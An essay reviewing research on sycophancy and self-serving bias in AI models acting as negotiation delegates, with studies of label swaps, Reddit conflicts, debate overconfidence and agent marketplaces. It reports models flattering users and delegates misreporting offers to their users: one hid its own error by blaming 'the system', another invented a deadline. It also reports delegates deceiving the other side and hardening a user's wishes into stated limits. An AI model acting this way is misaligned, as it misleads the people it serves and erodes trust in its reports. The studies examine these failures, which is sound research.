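Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested whether labeling one side of a dispute as the user's changes a model's judgment when the facts stay the same. They used 60 disputes about matters such as an overhanging tree, a loan or an inheritance. For each one, they wrote one set of facts and two paragraphs, one from each party's point of view. The model always saw both paragraphs in full, one labeled "my side of the story" and the other "their side of the story", and had to say in one word whether it sided with the user or the other person. The researchers tried both ways of assigning the labels and both paragraph orders for each dispute, which made 240 prompts.

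A language model gives every possible next word a probability. Christian and Mazor compared the probabilities of the two answers in *logits*, meaning the natural logarithm of the odds. Even odds are 0 logits, and each extra logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A probability of 90 per cent is about 2.2 logits, and 99 per cent is about 4.6.

Moving the "me" label from one party to the other shifted support for the same position by an average of 9.34 logits in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 16.10 in Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model. If GPT-4.1 would otherwise be evenly split on a dispute, a shift of 9.34 logits raises its probability of siding with a party from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent when that party's label changes from "them" to "me", the user. Qwen favoured the user in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1 favoured the user on average but favoured the other party in a minority of disputes.

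These numbers probably exaggerate how far a delegate's forecast would move. A model that must answer in one word often puts nearly all its probability on that word, so large logits are common, and a shift from 12 logits to 3 doesn't change the answer. The question, "would you side with me or with them?", also invites loyalty. A friend might answer "you" while thinking that the neighbour has a point about the tree. The experiment shows that the label changes the side a model picks when asked, but not that the model would predict a different verdict. It would be easy to test this by asking the same models what a court would award.

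### Telling a model to ignore the label

Christian and Mazor also told the models not to be sycophantic, to ignore the fact that one party was the user, or to answer as if they didn't know which party was the user. Qwen's shift stayed above 11 logits with each of these three instructions. GPT-4.1 still favoured the user under most instructions, by between 2.5 and 6.6 logits. But when the prompt said "Do not be sycophantic or biased in my favor", its judgment shifted against the user by 5.94 logits. In an evenly balanced dispute, this would leave the user with about a 5 per cent chance that GPT-4.1 would side with them.

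Warnings also did little to reduce the bias in people in the early motorcycle experiments, but the overcorrection is a new problem. A principal who asks for a frank opinion could get one that is skewed toward the opponent, and its toughness would seem reassuring.

These instructions fail partly because a model can't reliably work out what it would have said without a piece of information. Christian and Mazor also tested this on decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. GPT-4.1's answers differed by an average of 3.85 logits depending on whether the prompt mentioned the person's race and gender. When the prompt included these details but asked what the model would have decided without them, its answers were even further from the ones it gave when the details were left out, by an average of 9.24 logits.

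People in the timing experiment had to read the file before they learned their side, but a model that already knows its side can still consult a copy of itself that doesn't. Christian and Mazor gave the models the verdict of such a copy, which had read the same two accounts with the parties labelled by random letters, such as "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 accepted its copy's verdict in 79 per cent of cases and Qwen in 85 per cent. Seeing the copy's verdict removed much more of the shift than the instructions did, but some of it remained. GPT-4.1 accepted 83 per cent of the verdicts that favoured the user and 76 per cent of those that didn't.

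Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic", since they overruled an unbiased answer they had been shown. That may be too strong, because whatever biases a model's own verdict could also bias how much weight it gives to its copy's. A football fan can likewise find a referee's decision more convincing when it helps the home team, without meaning to cheat. Either way, the blind copy helps less if the delegate can ignore its answer. The models also rarely consulted a copy when given the choice, and when they did, they often left out information it needed.

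*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) tested six models with questions worded to push toward one answer or its opposite. The models' answers followed the wording more closely when the user sounded more certain. Asking the models not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. Having them consider what they would answer if the user had assumed the opposite brought the wording's effect close to zero, and they still responded to real evidence. Considering the opposite also helped people more than an appeal to be fair did.

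### Telling both parties they are right

Larger tests use posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the author was at fault. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, gave eight models 2,000 posts whose authors the readers had judged at fault. The models cleared the author in 42 per cent of cases on average, ranging from 18 to 65 per cent. The readers had also seen only the author's side, so missing facts alone can't explain why the models were more lenient.

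However, the models might be lenient toward everyone, not just the user. In a later version of the test, the researchers also presented each conflict from the other party's point of view. Eleven models told both parties that they had done nothing wrong in 48 per cent of conflicts. If two delegates did this in a lawsuit, each principal would go into the negotiation believing the other side had no case.

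Newer models still do this. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran 1,000 pairs of posts through ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using both the consumer app and the API, the connection that software developers use. DeepSeek cleared both parties in 82.3 per cent of pairs through the API but only 43.0 per cent in the app, while ChatGPT's rate was 24.2 percentage points higher in the app. The study could not isolate which feature of the apps caused these differences. Companies add their own hidden instructions and safety filters to their apps, so if a firm tests a model in the app and then builds a delegate on the API, the test results may not apply to the delegate.

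This test is less clean than swapping "me" and "them", because the second version of each post is a new text and the account changes along with the label. Leniency also remains a possible explanation, since a model that never blames anybody would clear both parties every time. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, audited the test and found that DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, sided with the narrator less. In the studies by Klem and Peters and by Christian and Mazor, the models had to answer immediately and in a word or so, while a real delegate would usually have time to think.

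There is some evidence that a model can judge a conflict one way and tell the user something else. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared independent evaluations by seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the same models' replies to the user. The replies were more agreeable or evasive. A model that only partly agreed with the user in its independent evaluation often endorsed the user's view completely in its reply or took no position.

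If that happens in a dispute, the delegate's underlying estimate may be better than its advice, and a differently worded question could reveal it. This is only partly reassuring, because the delegate's advice to the builder is also a reply to a user, and the builder would still turn down a good offer after reading it.

### Arguing for a side

An assigned advocate knows which side it is on and also has to produce arguments for that side, which stay in the text it works from. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, staged 60 policy debates among ten models. Each side gave three speeches, and after each of its own speeches a model privately stated its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two sides' estimates should average about 50 per cent, but the average was 72.9 per cent after the first speech, 77.7 after the second and 83.3 after the third.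 In 61.7 per cent of the debates, both sides ended up giving themselves at least a 75 per cent chance.

College debaters are also overconfident. In an earlier study that Prasad and Nguyen cite, they put their chances of winning at about 65 per cent on average. The models might have thought they were better debaters than their opponents, so the researchers also had each model debate an identical copy and told it that its opponent was equally capable. The average estimate still rose from 64.1 to 75.2 per cent. When the researchers told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50 per cent, the average estimate rose from 50.0 to 57.1 per cent.

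| Opponent | After first speech | After last speech |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| An identical copy | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| An identical copy, with odds stated as 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

Seeing only one side's case can explain why the models started out so confident, since each gave its first estimate after writing its own speech and before seeing its opponent's. It can't easily explain why their confidence then rose, because at every estimate a model had seen exactly one more speech from its own side than from the other. By the arithmetic of the ten facts, a reader who ignored the missing speech should have ended about as confident as it began, and a reader who allowed for it should have stayed near 50 per cent throughout.

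The models' beliefs may have changed, or the models may still have been arguing their case. Their estimates were private, and nobody had told them to be optimistic, so the estimates are better evidence of a changed judgment than anything a model says to please a user. But the models were predicting whether they would win a debate, not whether their side was right. The study also had no comparison group of models that read the debates without taking part, which would have shown how much of the confidence came from having a side and how much from a general tendency to give high numbers.

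When the researchers asked the models to think about why their opponent might win, the models' confidence rose by only about three points, from 67.0 to 70.1 per cent. Having a specific task helped the models, just as it helps people to list the weaknesses in their own case. The models were still too confident at the start.

*Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025) provides much weaker evidence of changed belief. In the study, OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 summarised 200 judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court from the perspective of a judge, a prosecutor or a lawyer for one of the parties, or with no role. The summaries the models wrote as lawyers included fewer of the facts than those they wrote as judges. In a smaller check of ten cases, three people with Swiss legal training overwhelmingly found that the lawyer summaries favoured the lawyer's side.

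Cho and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, which means interpreting evidence to support a conclusion one wants. But they instructed the lawyers to summarise the arguments that supported their client and rebut the likely counterarguments, while they instructed the judge to be impartial and the prosecutor to consider evidence on both sides. A model that followed these instructions would produce one-sided summaries as a lawyer and balanced ones as a judge, without any change in its view of the case. The researchers did not ask the models for that view. They also could not ask them to predict the outcome, because the judgments already contained it.

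The choice of facts wasn't clearly partisan either. For each summary, Cho and colleagues subtracted the share of unfavourable facts it included from the share of favourable ones. In criminal cases, the defence lawyer's summaries leaned toward the defence by 1.2 or 4.1 percentage points, depending on which AI model did the scoring. The summaries written without a role leaned slightly further toward the defence, by 4.7 or 4.8 points. The readers with legal training may have reacted more to emphasis and tone than to missing facts.

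These summaries could still mislead a delegate later. If the builder's delegate writes a partisan summary for the owner and then uses it as its own record of the file, that record will be one-sided.

Giving a model a stake of its own has had mixed effects. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to divide goods fairly among several people, either as an outsider or as one of the recipients. The change of role affected every model's answers, while people in an earlier study had shown no significant difference. In further versions of the task, the models sometimes took more for themselves and sometimes gave up goods to benefit the others.

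This fits the idea that the "self" in an AI delegate's self-serving bias is the user. Developers train models to help other people, so a model may strongly favor the person it is working for even if it doesn't strongly favor its own imaginary share. The experiment can't confirm this because it didn't include a user with a share.

### What training rewards

Many companies train their models on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same question, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. If people prefer to hear that they are right, the model could learn to tell them so. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that people do have this preference. In two experiments with a total of 1,604 participants, people rated sycophantic answers about a conflict 9 per cent higher in quality than answers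 that didn't flatter the user. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again.

The preference for more agreeable answers is much weaker in the data that companies train on. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public datasets. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. It was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

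For a delegate in a dispute, the most relevant cases are those in which a user makes an unjustified claim about right and wrong between people. The datasets differed sharply on these cases. Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the answers they like, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. Community Alignment, designed to capture a range of values across five countries, slightly favoured the less agreeable one. So whether preference training teaches a model to take the user's side in a quarrel may depend a lot on whose preferences the company collects.

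Companies also use AI models to grade answers against written criteria during training, and these criteria can accidentally reward agreement. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write criteria for "social harmony", one criterion rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model on criteria for 20 such values, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. The trained models wrongly agreed with the user in 39.9 per cent of cases, compared with 36.9 per cent for models trained on the opposite criteria. All 20 comparisons went in the same direction, but the effect was modest, and 20 values chosen at random gave mixed results.

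Much of the habit may appear before preference training begins. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive training stages in open models. Before one of them, SmolLM3, was trained to imitate example answers, it gave emotional reassurance to 4.7 per cent of the forum posters whom readers had judged at fault. This rose to 62.0 per cent after that training, then fell to 52.1 per cent after preference training. Reassuring someone isn't the same as telling them they are right, and this is one small model. But the result suggests that users' approval isn't the only cause, because an assistant can also pick up a supportive manner from the examples it copies.

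None of these experiments rewarded a model for getting a good deal. Training a delegate on the size of its settlements would add that incentive, and results for chatbots don't show how it would affect the delegate's forecasts.

### A long conversation with one side

A negotiation delegate may exchange dozens of messages with its principal. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 students, who sent about 90 queries each. They then had each of five models give personal advice without this history, with the full conversations, and with a *memory profile*, a short summary of what the chatbot had learned about the person. The profiles made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45 per cent more likely to side with the user and Claude Sonnet 4 33 per cent more likely. GPT 5.1 did not change significantly with either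 the profiles or the full conversations.

Part of the effect doesn't depend on knowing the user. Llama 4 Scout became 15 per cent more agreeable after artificial conversations that didn't come from any participant. But in a larger test, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages in which users made claims, many of which needed correcting. A long series of unrelated science and coding questions slightly reduced wrongful agreement, so length alone wasn't the problem. One paragraph about the user, placed just before the message, raised wrongful agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points, while a paragraph about somebody else made little difference.

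That paragraph raised wrongful agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Without any profile, the rates ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent, so some recent models now almost never agree with users who are plainly wrong. This is encouraging, but a delegate's judgment is most at risk when the evidence is ambiguous and neither side is plainly wrong. The high rates that Klem and Peters found in 2026 models came from conflicts of this kind, where a model can favour the user without contradicting any fact.

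Users who keep pressing an opinion have a larger effect. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested 13 models in conversations with AI-simulated users who held fixed views. The share of verdicts that matched the user's view rose from 22 to 71 per cent during one type of conversation and from 41 to 78 per cent during another. If equal numbers of users argued for and against each opinion, a model with a settled view could match at most half of them. Rates above 70 per cent would therefore mean that many verdicts depended on which side the user took, even allowing for models that reasonably changed their minds after hearing a good argument.

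An AI model scored whether each reply took a side. Four such judges all agreed on only about 70 per cent of conversations, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The direction of the shift is still a concern for a delegate, because it receives messages from its principal throughout the negotiation, usually about why the principal is right. The opponent's messages might provide some balance, but the delegate reads those to answer them.

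### When the principal believes the flattery

A delegate's skewed answer can also change the principal's mind. In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues had 804 people imagine themselves in a conflict in which Reddit readers had found them at fault. People who read an AI reply that supported them rated how right they were 62 per cent higher than people who read one that agreed with the Reddit readers. In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a real past conflict with an AI over eight rounds. The sycophantic version raised the rating by 25 per cent and made people 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

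Some of this difference may come from the critical AI making people humbler, since the study compared the two AIs with each other and not with people who had received no advice. The sycophantic replies also mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. In a negotiation, the other side's point of view is what a principal most needs to know to see why an offer might be reasonable.

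The builder decides the lowest settlement the delegate may accept. A builder who leaves the first conversation feeling wronged may raise that minimum from $20,000 to $27,000. If the owner will pay no more than $26,000, the talks then fail, even if the delegate's private forecast of the award was correct.

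## What AI delegates do in negotiations

How readily an AI concedes partly determines whether its skewed judgment leads to an impasse. Researchers have mostly studied AI concessions in negotiations over sales and the division of goods, where nobody has to predict a verdict.

### Bargaining with and without a user

Pan and colleagues ran the most direct test of what a principal's involvement adds, with 11,200 negotiations across eight models and seven games. In half of them, both delegates worked alone from written instructions that included their principal's preferences. In the other half, one delegate also had a user, played by another AI model, and had to learn the preferences from that user. This delegate talked to the user before the first offer, could ask for guidance later, and needed the user's consent to close a deal. Both delegates in each negotiation ran on the same model, so neither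 side had a better negotiator.

Delegates with a user earned 13.7 points more on average, on a scale where 100 is the highest average payout in the settings compared. The gain was 35.8 points in the sale of a single item and 25.9 points in the division of $100, where one side's gain is the other's loss. There was no significant gain in two games about dividing several kinds of goods, where both sides can benefit by swapping things they value differently. Claude Sonnet 5 hardly benefited from having a user, while the other seven models gained between 9.6 and 19.0 points.

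Delegates with a user also bargained harder than those without one. Their opening offers were more extreme on average, and their concessions were smaller in six of the seven games. They made 5.0 offers per negotiation, compared with 2.9 for delegates without a user.

This could be self-serving bias, if having someone to work for made a delegate think better of its side. Pan and colleagues tested how much the user's mere presence contributed by trying a passive user, which stated its preferences at the start, answered every later question with "I'll leave it to you" and approved any deal. Another version gave real advice before the first offer and was passive afterward.

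| User | Change in payout | Misconduct toward the user | Misconduct toward the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |
| Advises at the start, then passive | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Passive | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| None | – | – | 2.6% |

The payout gain disappeared when the user was passive, so it came from what the active user said. In one published transcript, the user tells its delegate to open with "a strong but negotiable proposal". The gain also varied with the model playing the user. In a smaller test with three of the models, it was 24.9 per cent in the $100 game when GPT-5.6 Terra was the user and 10.8 per cent when Claude Sonnet 5 was. Much of the harder bargaining may therefore come from delegates following their users' advice.

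Unlike the payout gain, misconduct occurs even without a user who gives advice. The last column is the better evidence, because a delegate can mislead the other side with or without a user. Longer talks give a delegate more chances to misbehave, but they explained only about a third of the increase in misconduct toward the other side when the user was active.

These results don't show what the delegates believed, because Pan and colleagues did not ask them what a fair deal would be, and the games had no court award for them to predict.

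### Turning wishes into demands

Preference hardening occurred in 2.92 per cent of negotiations without a user and 17.35 per cent of those with one. In one negotiation, the user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the delegate told the other side that it was "non-negotiable".

One of the games shows how this could cause an impasse. The seller of a bicycle wants $700 to $800 but would accept as little as $650. The buyer has a budget of $720 but can stretch to $750, so they can settle anywhere from $650 to $750. If both delegates treat the preferred figures as limits, the range shrinks to $700–$720. If the seller's delegate insists on the $800 asking price, no deal is possible because the buyer can't pay that much. A delegate that only talks this way can still back down, but the negotiation could fail if it sticks to its claim or if the other side believes it and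 gives up.

Hardening had almost no correlation with payouts (0.08), so users seem to have gained little from it. It also isn't good evidence of skewed judgment, because a delegate can exaggerate how firm its user is while judging the case accurately, which is closer to bluffing. The increase may also have occurred because users who talk about their preferences give the delegate more flexible wishes to harden, or because longer talks give it more opportunities. Pan and colleagues do not report the rate of hardening with a passive user, which would help separate these explanations.

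Delegates sometimes present a user's wish as a requirement when advising that user. In a game about dividing camping supplies, a delegate told its user that a deal worth 16 points fell short of the user's "acceptable minimum" of 19 and recommended rejecting it, which the user did. The user's instructions contained no such minimum, walking away was worth only 5 points, and the delegate had proposed the division itself.

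Another transcript comes closer to the human pattern, in which a mistake that favours one's own side gets in the way of a deal. The other side offered a user two hats, but the delegate reported the offer as two hats and a ball, and the user approved. In its private reasoning, the delegate then noticed the mistake, but it told the user that "the system" wanted to confirm a different division. The user refused the real offer, worth 6 points, because it expected 7, even though it would have scored nothing without a deal.

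That delegate misread an offer rather than weighing ambiguous evidence in its user's favour, and a more careful model might not make the same mistake. Claude Haiku 4.5 misreported something to its user in 46.0 per cent of negotiations, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 1.3 per cent.

### How often the talks fail

Pan and colleagues include failed negotiations in their average payouts, counting each at its no-deal payout, usually zero, but they do not say how often their delegates failed to agree. An average payout can rise even as more talks fail. Suppose a sale creates $50 for two sides to share. A delegate that always settles for half earns $25. One that holds out for $40, and gets it 80 per cent of the time, averages $32, even though a fifth of its negotiations fail. The other side's average drops from $25 to $8.

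*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) does report how often negotiations over car sales ended without a deal. A buyer's delegate and a seller's delegate, both running on the Chinese model Qwen3-235B, negotiated ten terms such as price, delivery date and warranty. Each delegate knew how much its own side valued each term. In some negotiations, one or both also got a ranked list of the other side's priorities. In a second experiment, some pairs had to write a trade plan before every offer, naming something to give up and something to ask for in return. Each row of the table covers 100 negotiations.

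| Experiment | Who knew the other side's priorities | Trade plan | Talks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Neither | No | 13% |
| First | Buyer only | No | 12% |
| First | Seller only | No | 22% |
| First | Both | No | 14% |
| Second | Neither | No | 5% |
| Second | Neither | Yes | 5% |
| Second | Both | No | 13% |
| Second | Both | Yes | 20% |

In these talks, the researchers set each side's reservation value at the worst contract within its permitted range, so almost any contract within both ranges beat no deal. The talks therefore did not fail for lack of a bargaining zone. The two delegates also had no verdict to disagree about. They may have run out of turns while holding out for better terms. Whatever the reason, a tester needs to know this background rate of failure before blaming an impasse on bias.

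The failure rates are also noisy. The same set-up, with no shared priorities and no plan, produced 13 failures in one batch of 100 negotiations and 5 in the other. A tester would need about 440 negotiations in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the true failure rate from 13 to 20 per cent. Running that many with law students would require a lot of participants, but it is feasible with AI delegates.

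### Giving ground for nothing

In the car sales, telling only the seller's delegate what the buyer wanted helped the buyer, although it should have helped the seller. On a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is ideal, the buyer's average result rose from 0.650 to 0.719, while the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402.

The delegates understood the lists, and their written reasoning often identified the other side's priorities correctly. But the sellers' delegates tended to move their offers toward what the buyer wanted without getting much in return. When the two sides preferred different options for features such as the model or the interior, the buyer got their choice between 63 and 91 per cent of the time, depending on the feature. Sellers who conceded on the model or the interior got prices that differed by less than $1,000 on average from those of sellers who didn't.

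The buyers' delegates, which ran on the same model, tended to hold back what the seller wanted. A general eagerness to agree would have affected both roles, so it can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the model learned from text in which salespeople try to please customers, but Cosentino and colleagues did not test this.

The trade plans were meant to make the delegates ask for something in return. They made individual offers look more strategic but did not make the final deals more efficient. One delegate would propose a sensible exchange, and the other would respond with an equally sensible one that was incompatible with the first.

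The final price of the car followed the first price either delegate proposed, and depended little on how much the two sides cared about price. This is *anchoring*, in which an early number pulls later ones toward it. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, found a similar pattern in a simpler sale. They drew the seller's cost at random between 20 and 40 and the buyer's value between 60 and 80, and had models bargain against copies of themselves in 100 games. On a scale from the seller's cost (0) to the buyer's value (1), the correlation between opening and final prices was 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

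These correlations probably exaggerate the influence of the opening offer. Suppose the seller always opens at 60 and the final price is always 50. With a cost of 20 and a value of 60, the two positions are 1.00 and 0.75. With a cost of 40 and a value of 80, they are 0.50 and 0.25. The positions move together even though neither price changed. This matters here because the models tended to open at the same round numbers, especially 50, whatever the item had cost them. Using a different measure, Pan and colleagues found a weaker correlation of 0.39 between how extreme an opening offer was and the payout. None of the three studies randomized the opening offers, which would be the cleanest way to measure their effect.

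If a delegate barely uses its own side's priorities when it bargains, it may also make little use of its forecast of a court award. A skewed forecast might then affect little beyond the opening offer. In Thompson and Loewenstein's wage talks, people who disagreed more about the fair wage had longer strikes, but AI delegates might disagree just as much and still settle.

This could change, because the car sales used a model from 2025 and newer models may be better at acting on the information they have. That would improve an unbiased delegate but could cause more impasses with a biased one, because a delegate that consistently acts on a forecast of $30,000 will refuse offers that a more suggestible delegate would take.

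### How a readiness to agree can hide a bias

In the builder's dispute, the delegates' skewed forecasts implied that the builder should accept no less than $26,000 and the owner should pay no more than $22,000. Suppose that each delegate concedes whenever the talks stall, and they settle at $24,000. Each has then accepted a deal $2,000 worse than the limit its own forecast implied. An observer would still see a sensible deal and no sign of bias, because $24,000 is what a neutral reader would expect the court to award.

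The builder does worse if only the builder's delegate gives way. The delegate might privately predict $30,000 but still accept $17,000. A trial would have netted the builder $20,000 on average, so the settlement leaves the builder $3,000 worse off. A study that looked only at failed negotiations would count this settlement as a success.

A tester can catch this by recording the delegate's private forecast before the talks and comparing it with the final deal. If the delegate has learned nothing new but often accepts less than its forecast minus the trial costs, it isn't bargaining according to its forecast. The tester still has to swap the sides to check whether the forecast itself is biased.

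In several of the misconduct examples that Pan and colleagues published, the delegates also push toward a quick deal. One told its user that it would close the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no clock. Another promised its user to counter at $42 before accepting $43, but it accepted $43 without countering and then reported that the other side had held firm.

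Ríos and colleagues cite an earlier study of consumer markets by Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues, in which some delegates exceeded their user's budget and others deadlocked even though the two sides' interests overlapped. A low rate of deadlock is therefore not enough to recommend a delegate, because it may be agreeing to terms that its user ruled out.

### Trading belongings and books

In *Project Deal*, Anthropic had AI delegates trade real goods on behalf of real people. In interviews of less than ten minutes, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their delegate should bargain. Each delegate had $100 to spend. The delegates then traded over Slack without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once and carried out the deals from one, in which the delegates agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

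The delegates listed more than 500 items and most did not sell, but the share left unsold doesn't measure how often negotiations ended in impasse. Many items may never have had a buyer willing to pay the seller's minimum, and a seller whose talks failed could try another buyer.

Participants rated the fairness of the deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the ratings averaged about 4. This average may not be evidence that the principals were unbiased. If one end of the scale meant unfair to the buyer and the other meant unfair to the seller, ratings from buyers who felt overcharged and sellers who felt underpaid would cancel out.

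In two of the four markets, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus completed about two more deals per person than Haiku. For the same item, it got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

The participants barely noticed the difference between the models, rating their deals as equally fair (4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku). Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of these markets and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. People who couldn't tell that they had sold a bicycle too cheaply would probably also struggle to tell that their delegate's forecast of a verdict was too high.

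Instructions to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. Sellers who gave such instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for the asking prices, the advantage shrank to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions did not pay significantly less either. Participants chose their own instructions, though, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison of models, which Anthropic assigned at random.

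A more controlled sequel, *Project Swap*, had delegates trade books for employees in six offices. Each person chatted with Claude for about five minutes and also ranked ten books. The delegate's ranking agreed with its person's on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by guessing, which Anthropic considers surprisingly good for such a short chat. Anthropic found that the delegates traded well and that the market fell short mainly because they had too little information about the people they represented. When it re-ran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, the choice of model again affected the negotiations more than the instructions did.

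This seems to conflict with the finding that a user's advice raised payouts. But users in that experiment could answer questions during the talks, while participants in *Project Deal* gave their instructions once and then had no further say. Each delegate in the games could also negotiate with only one opponent, so holding out may have worked better there than in a market where the opponent could deal with someone else.

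For a principal worried about bias, the choice of model may matter more than the wording of the instructions. This fits the earlier finding that telling a model to ignore which party was the user did not reliably remove its favouritism. But neither trading experiment measured bias. A delegate with too little information about someone's taste in books will make mistakes, but there is no reason to expect those mistakes to favour that person.

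### What the games leave out

Most of these games give the delegate, or its user, the value of a deal as a number. In the single-item sale, the seller's side knows that the item costs 40 to make and that the seller earns nothing without a deal, so it has nothing to forecast. A model could have the bias and not show it in a game that lacks the motorcycle file's ambiguity.

Pan and colleagues point out that in several existing benchmarks, including PieArena (2026), each AI model negotiates for itself rather than for a user. Such tests can measure how well a model bargains but not whether it favours a user it represents.

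Delegates argue about fairness even when the payoffs are plain numbers. In one transcript, two delegates were dividing $100. The one that held the money had offered $10, and the other had lowered its demand from $95 to $75. The first compared the shares and argued that $75 would leave its side with only a quarter of the money, while the second compared the concessions and argued that it had moved by $20 and the first by only $10. Each used the standard that favored its own side, much as people did in the lottery-ticket experiment.

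In its private reasoning, however, the first delegate wrote that its objective was still to hand over as little as possible. The second warned that both sides could end up with nothing, but noted privately that 30 turns remained and there was no urgency. These delegates were using fairness as a tactic, and nothing in the transcript suggests that either had persuaded itself of its own arguments. This is only one transcript, and a delegate's written reasoning may not reveal everything that influences its offers.

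No published experiment appears to have repeated the motorcycle case with AI delegates on opposite sides. Some studies find that a model's judgment shifts toward its user, and others find that delegates bargain harder when a user advises them, but the studies measured these effects in different tasks. To show that the shift in judgment leads to impasse, an experiment would need to collect private forecasts, fairness judgments and settlements from the same negotiations, and have some delegates read the case file before they learn their side.

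The original file may no longer be suitable for such a test. Researchers have published the judge's award of $30,560 many times since 1993, so a model could recall it from its training data. Both delegates would then predict the award accurately and seem unbiased. A better test would use a newly written dispute, decided by several judges whose rulings stay unpublished until the experiment is over.

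## Building a delegate that is loyal and still judges accurately

Developers can decide what a good delegate would look like before anyone runs that experiment. Whether a principal should accept an offer depends on what the principal wants and on what will happen if the talks fail. Loyalty should shape the delegate's goals. A loyal delegate pursues the principal's aims, keeps the principal's secrets and doesn't compromise either to please the other side. But if the talks fail and the dispute goes to court, the court will award the same amount whichever side asked for a forecast, so the delegate's estimate of the award should not depend on which side it represents.

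### An offer the client should take

Suppose an employee sues a former employer for $90,000. A neutral reader of the file would give her a 40 per cent chance of winning, and a trial would cost her $12,000. On average, she would come away with 0.4 × $90,000 − $12,000 = $24,000. The employer offers $30,000. If she cares only about the money and doesn't mind risk, she should take it.

Her delegate, however, estimates her chance of winning at 55 per cent, so it values a trial at $37,500 and advises her to refuse the offer. Following this advice costs her $6,000 on average, and in 60 of 100 such cases she wins nothing and owes $12,000.

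Making the delegate more loyal would not correct this. If a delegate with the right forecast counted every dollar for the employee twice, it would value the offer at $60,000 and the trial at $48,000, and it would still recommend the offer. Extra loyalty raises the value of both options by the same proportion, while an inflated forecast raises only the value of the trial.

The employee may have good reasons to refuse anyway. If a public ruling is worth $10,000 to her, a trial is worth $34,000 in all, and a loyal delegate should help her go to trial. It should still tell her that she will probably lose. A delegate that overstated her odds as about 51 per cent would give the same advice, but she would go to trial without knowing the risk.

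She also knows much more about her own wishes than about what a court will do. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) discusses training agents to be "humble" about their principal's goals, so that they ask when they are unsure. Asking is a sensible way to find out how much she values a ruling, but if the delegate asked her whether she will win, her answer would mostly reflect her own bias.

The legal idea of loyalty fits this division. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes it as maximising the principal's benefit above all else, and argues that developers should train AI agents to be loyal except where that would break the law. A delegate can't reliably maximise the principal's benefit if it misjudges one of the two options.

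### The case for a stubborn delegate

A biased delegate may still get better settlements. In the 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that bargainers can gain by giving up their freedom to back down. In the builder's dispute, the owner expects a trial to cost $28,000. If the owner can see that the builder's delegate can't accept less than $26,000, the owner's best choice is to pay at least that much. A sincere belief can have the same effect, because a delegate that expects an award of $30,000 will go to court rather than accept $25,000.

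Bar-Gill (2006), in *The Evolution and Persistence of Optimism in Litigation*, uses this argument to explain why lawyers remain optimistic. Optimistic lawyers make credible threats to go to trial and win better settlements, so they attract business and others imitate them. But the optimism that survives in the model is moderate, because too much of it sends too many cases to trial. An earlier version of the paper was titled *The Success and Survival of Cautious Optimism* (Bar-Gill, 2002).

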